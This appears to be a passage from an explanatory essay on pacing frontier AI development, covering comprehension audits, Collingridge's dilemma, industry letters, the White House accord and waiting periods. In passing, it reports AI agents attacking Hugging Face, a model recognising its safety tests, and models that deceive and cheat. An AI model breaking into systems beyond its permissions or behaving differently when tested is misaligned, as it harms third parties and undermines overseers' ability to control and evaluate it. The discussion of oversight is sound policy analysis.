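Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose to test the engineers. A *comprehension audit* resembles the oral examination for a doctorate, and it has six stages:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge join the company for an extended period and learn its systems and methods, much as new engineers would.
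2. They follow the research as it happens, and watch for signs that people have stopped examining what their agents produce.
3. They choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, either at random or because it looks risky.
4. They study it, then question the team at short notice. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. At least one member must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the reasons for each choice, and someone must be reasonably familiar with the results.
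5. The team passes, passes on condition that it fills a gap, or fails. After a failure, the company pauses release of everything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its right to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile.
6. A review board looks for trends across the audits and adjusts the standards.

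The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the work, because otherwise people could cram just before the audit. A ban on using AI to answer the auditors' questions would need some enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next run, despite explicit warnings.

If a share *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

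1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 17 audits every three months, the chance of finding at least one failure in that period is 99% if 25% of the work would fail, but only 58% if 5% would. Raising the chance to 99% in the second case would take 90 audits. A small programme could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but might easily miss a local one.

Nobody has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules need testing in practice. Few outsiders know enough to examine frontier researchers, and those who do may depend on the company being audited for access or income. Ideally, Bodkin and colleagues would have a regulator require the audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

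The audits would have a large advantage over code review because the number needed depends on the failure rate, not on how much code the company produces. If output grew tenfold, auditors would not have to do ten times as much work. But to keep passing, engineers would have to limit their output to what they could explain, while a competitor without audits could produce as much as its agents could write.

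## Can development be slowed to match understanding?

Auditors can stop a company from releasing work its engineers can't explain only if someone has the power to make the company wait and is willing to use it. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people rarely use such power in time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time researchers had established how badly leaded petrol harmed children, engineers had designed engines and refineries around it, and many countries took decades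 to get rid of it.

Collingridge expected people to remain largely ignorant of a new technology's effects, so he did not think better forecasts would solve this. He wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct, choosing options whose faults show early, do little damage in the meantime, and are quick and cheap to fix. By this reasoning, a country unsure how much electricity it will need should build several small power stations instead of one large reactor that takes ten years to finish.

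Faster adoption can remove the time between noticing a harm and being unable to undo it. If a product's harm becomes visible after two years and society depends on the product after five, people have three years to act. If society depends on it after one year, they have none. Slow adoption of AI would preserve this time, at least for harms that need wide adoption.

Individual models are fairly easy to correct, as when OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. But a company can't quickly replace years of code that nobody there has read, and nobody can recall a model whose parameters are free to download. Governments also take a long time to act on what they know. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

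In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed applying something close to Collingridge's remedy to safety rules themselves. He thought mature risk management methods could easily take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep finding and fixing their flaws, as they do with products. But a company can also revise a commitment because keeping it has become expensive.

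### Two letters and a dropped promise

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

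No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and under the new version of the policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

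The next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry in July 2026. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier company signed it. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to support, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it publicly.

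Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that preparing the option of a slowdown makes sense even for people who doubt the danger. A government that has worked out how to verify a slowdown can still decide against one, but one that waits for an emergency may find that the tools take years to build. Preparing early matches Collingridge's advice, since it keeps a later choice open at a modest cost.

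### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

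His plan starts with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.

Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so they would need government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

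Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Seventeen days later, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure faults are fixed. The controls are supposed to stop models from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or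 testing method, and none of its layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the industry should slow down enough to get through this stage safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect its parameters from theft and improve alignment, and may wait longer if that work is unfinished.

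Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model during this period for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability and let a government agency extend the wait. He also wants companies to assess risks before they start training a model or using it internally, and regulators to have the power to block either. These rules would cover internal tests such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

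A waiting period costs less time than it seems to, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If they work *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

days. The next table uses invented values of *g*.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
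| 1.2 times | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 5 times | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

The rule therefore slows research only slightly while each new model contributes little to it, but would slow it much more if AI started to do most of the research. This is useful because people disagree about whether that will happen. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. If they are right, the wait would be mostly unnecessary, but it would also do little to slow research.

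Meanwhile, people have the full 14 days to study the new model. That is enough time to run a set of prepared tests, but researchers were still working out how the attack on Hugging Face happened months later.

The rule also has a large exemption that lets Anthropic use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. Safety research can also make a model more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins.

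### What the companies did meanwhile

According to the same post, a more basic problem with the six-week delay is that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but only Anthropic can say when it ends. The company also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

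These releases do not directly contradict the essay, since Amodei asked for capabilities to improve more slowly, and a company can sell a finished model while it delays the next one. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is harder to reconcile with the essay, because part of that work happened after he called for a slowdown.

Anthropic's finances give it reasons not to slow down. Zvi reads its prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" and has AI improve AI. He also quotes a report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. It can use that computing power to serve customers or do safety research, but it has to pay for it either way.

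OpenAI's record is mixed too. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of their tests, but OpenAI released it anyway.

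The executives may sincerely want a general slowdown and still think that slowing down alone would only hand their customers to a competitor. But Anthropic's promise to pause did not last, and it later delayed a model by choice, so its written commitments have been a poor guide to its conduct. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments too, and thinks self-regulation is not enough.

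### Rivals who keep going

Slowing down is difficult because, as Rodriguez describes, each week that a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its own framework makes a similar allowance. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

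Countries face the same problem with more at stake. Suppose racing would raise a trailing country's chance of winning a prize by 30 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points. Racing then looks worthwhile to that country unless it thinks the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad for it as the prize would be good.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute examines this kind of race between two players. As The New Indian Express describes it, the worst case for a cautious leader is that it pauses and the other side uses the time to catch up. In the model, this situation ends when the country that is behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips does not end it. Amodei relies heavily on chip controls and says much less about sharing evidence of incidents with China, which the model supports. A model with two players and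 a handful of numbers is a weak basis for foreign policy, but this criticism of Amodei is fair, since a government that has seen no evidence of danger has no reason to stop.

So far neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that in May Trump cancelled signing an order on AI because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he later signed made government review of new models voluntary. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

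Some technology executives disagree with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can wait without a treaty, but not that every company will. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objected to Amodei's earlier warnings in 2025, arguing that developers make AI safe by working in the open, where others can examine it. Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells the chips, but his point about openness has some force. Embedded evaluators are a very limited form of openness, and a slowdown agreed among a few large companies could also protect them from new competitors.

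### Checking a speed limit

Even governments that wanted a slowdown would have to check that the others were keeping to it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. Amodei models a speed limit on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a more powerful model looks from outside like one answering everyday questions.

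Embedded evaluators could see the difference if the company lets them look. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have already failed to give evaluators employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required tests and audits will achieve much unless somebody explains what happens to a company that fails them. China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators.

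To enforce a speed limit on AI development, regulators would also need to measure its speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic had such a wide range that a regulator could not have used it to tell whether the company was exceeding a limit of twice the old pace. This may be why Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety measures. Regulators would then need to test individual models rather than measure the pace of development, although he proposes no values for the thresholds.

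### What waiting costs, and what it might save

Amodei opens his September essay with the strongest reason not to slow development. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model would lead to a cure, patients may die because of a six-week delay.

How many patients lose out depends on what happens after the discovery. If the drug could go straight into trials, discovering it six weeks later means patients get it six weeks later. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, the new one would have had to wait anyway, and the delay may not affect patients at all. Rodriguez adds that people would keep the models they have and could go on finding new uses for them. They would lose only what the next model could do that the present ones can't.

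Slowing down may also help progress. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about doing things carefully to avoid having to redo them.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how haste can lose time. The British company de Havilland put it into service in 1952, years ahead of its competitors. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. An improved Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as the larger Boeing 707, which took most of the market.

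But more time might not have saved the Comet. De Havilland had tested a fuselage for fatigue and got a reassuring result. Engineers had earlier put the same fuselage under unusually high pressure, which had strengthened the metal. Repeating that test for another year would have produced the same misleading result.

### Whether the extra time produces understanding

Not understanding AI systems is a reason to slow down only if somebody uses the time to understand them, and if time is what they lack. Amodei says he opposed a pause in 2023 for this reason, asking "*what would you do with the extra time?*" He compares studying the dangers of powerful AI using that year's models to studying human psychology using bacteria. Present models can deceive, cheat and act as agents, so he thinks another year or two to study them would be useful.

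AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument against slowing early: safety work probably goes best just before developers build the dangerous system. The argument is plausible, but it includes no criterion for when to stop. Next year's models will be more useful to study than this year's, so a developer could put off slowing down every year until it was too late.

A one-time delay also does less than a lasting change. In the earlier invented example, with a release every 4 months and each release needing 10 months of work, two teams fall another 2 months of work behind each time. A single six-week delay gives the two teams 3 extra months of work in total. That makes up the shortfall from one and a half releases, after which they start falling behind again. Releasing every 5 months would stop the backlog from growing, and so would adding a third team while keeping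 the 4-month schedule.

By that reasoning, Anthropic's staff changes could matter more than its delay. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. Diario TI adds that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Much of that security work, though useful, protects the models from theft, which a company can do without understanding them. Amodei does want more time for interpretability, among other things, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither the accord nor the waiting period requires a company to show that it learned anything.

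### Understanding as a condition of release

A fixed pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposed that a release should instead depend on what the person who approves it understands. This would test the executive who has to answer for the decision, whereas Bodkin's comprehension audits would test the engineers who did the work.

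One argument starts from the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one used to be good evidence that the writers understood the system. It no longer is, because people work under more time pressure and AI can write a convincing case that nobody involved has thought through.

The method therefore adds two documents. Experts write an account of why the available knowledge is good enough for this decision. Among other things, they must identify the simplifications they rely on and explain why each is close enough to the truth. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement about four things:

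- the argument that the system is safe
- the system itself and where people will use it
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be making, compared with the alternatives

The decision-maker must be able to explain each decision, reason through it, predict what would change if the circumstances did, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Possible tests include defending the safety case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. Executives may rely on specialists for parts they can't follow, but must say where they do and why the specialists deserve their trust.

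They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not know how a particular test works internally, which is harmless if they need only its result. But if the safety of the release depends on an assumption the executive only half understands, they should not approve it until somebody closes that gap or justifies relying on an expert. The verdict is "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient", and outsiders can inspect the record behind it.

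Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write their code. They began with Google DeepMind's real safety case for Gemini 2.5 and found weaknesses they couldn't fix for this purpose. They narrowed the use, added controls, and finally replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller decision to invest in better controls and gather evidence. The method therefore slowed the company down and gave it a plan for using the time. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped build.

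The trial shows that people can carry out much of the paperwork. Barrett and colleagues also designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them, and the researchers do not say who should judge the answers or how strictly. This matters most for the list of gaps, because an executive who wants to release a model but can't explain its behavior has a strong incentive to write that the decision doesn't depend on knowing the explanation.
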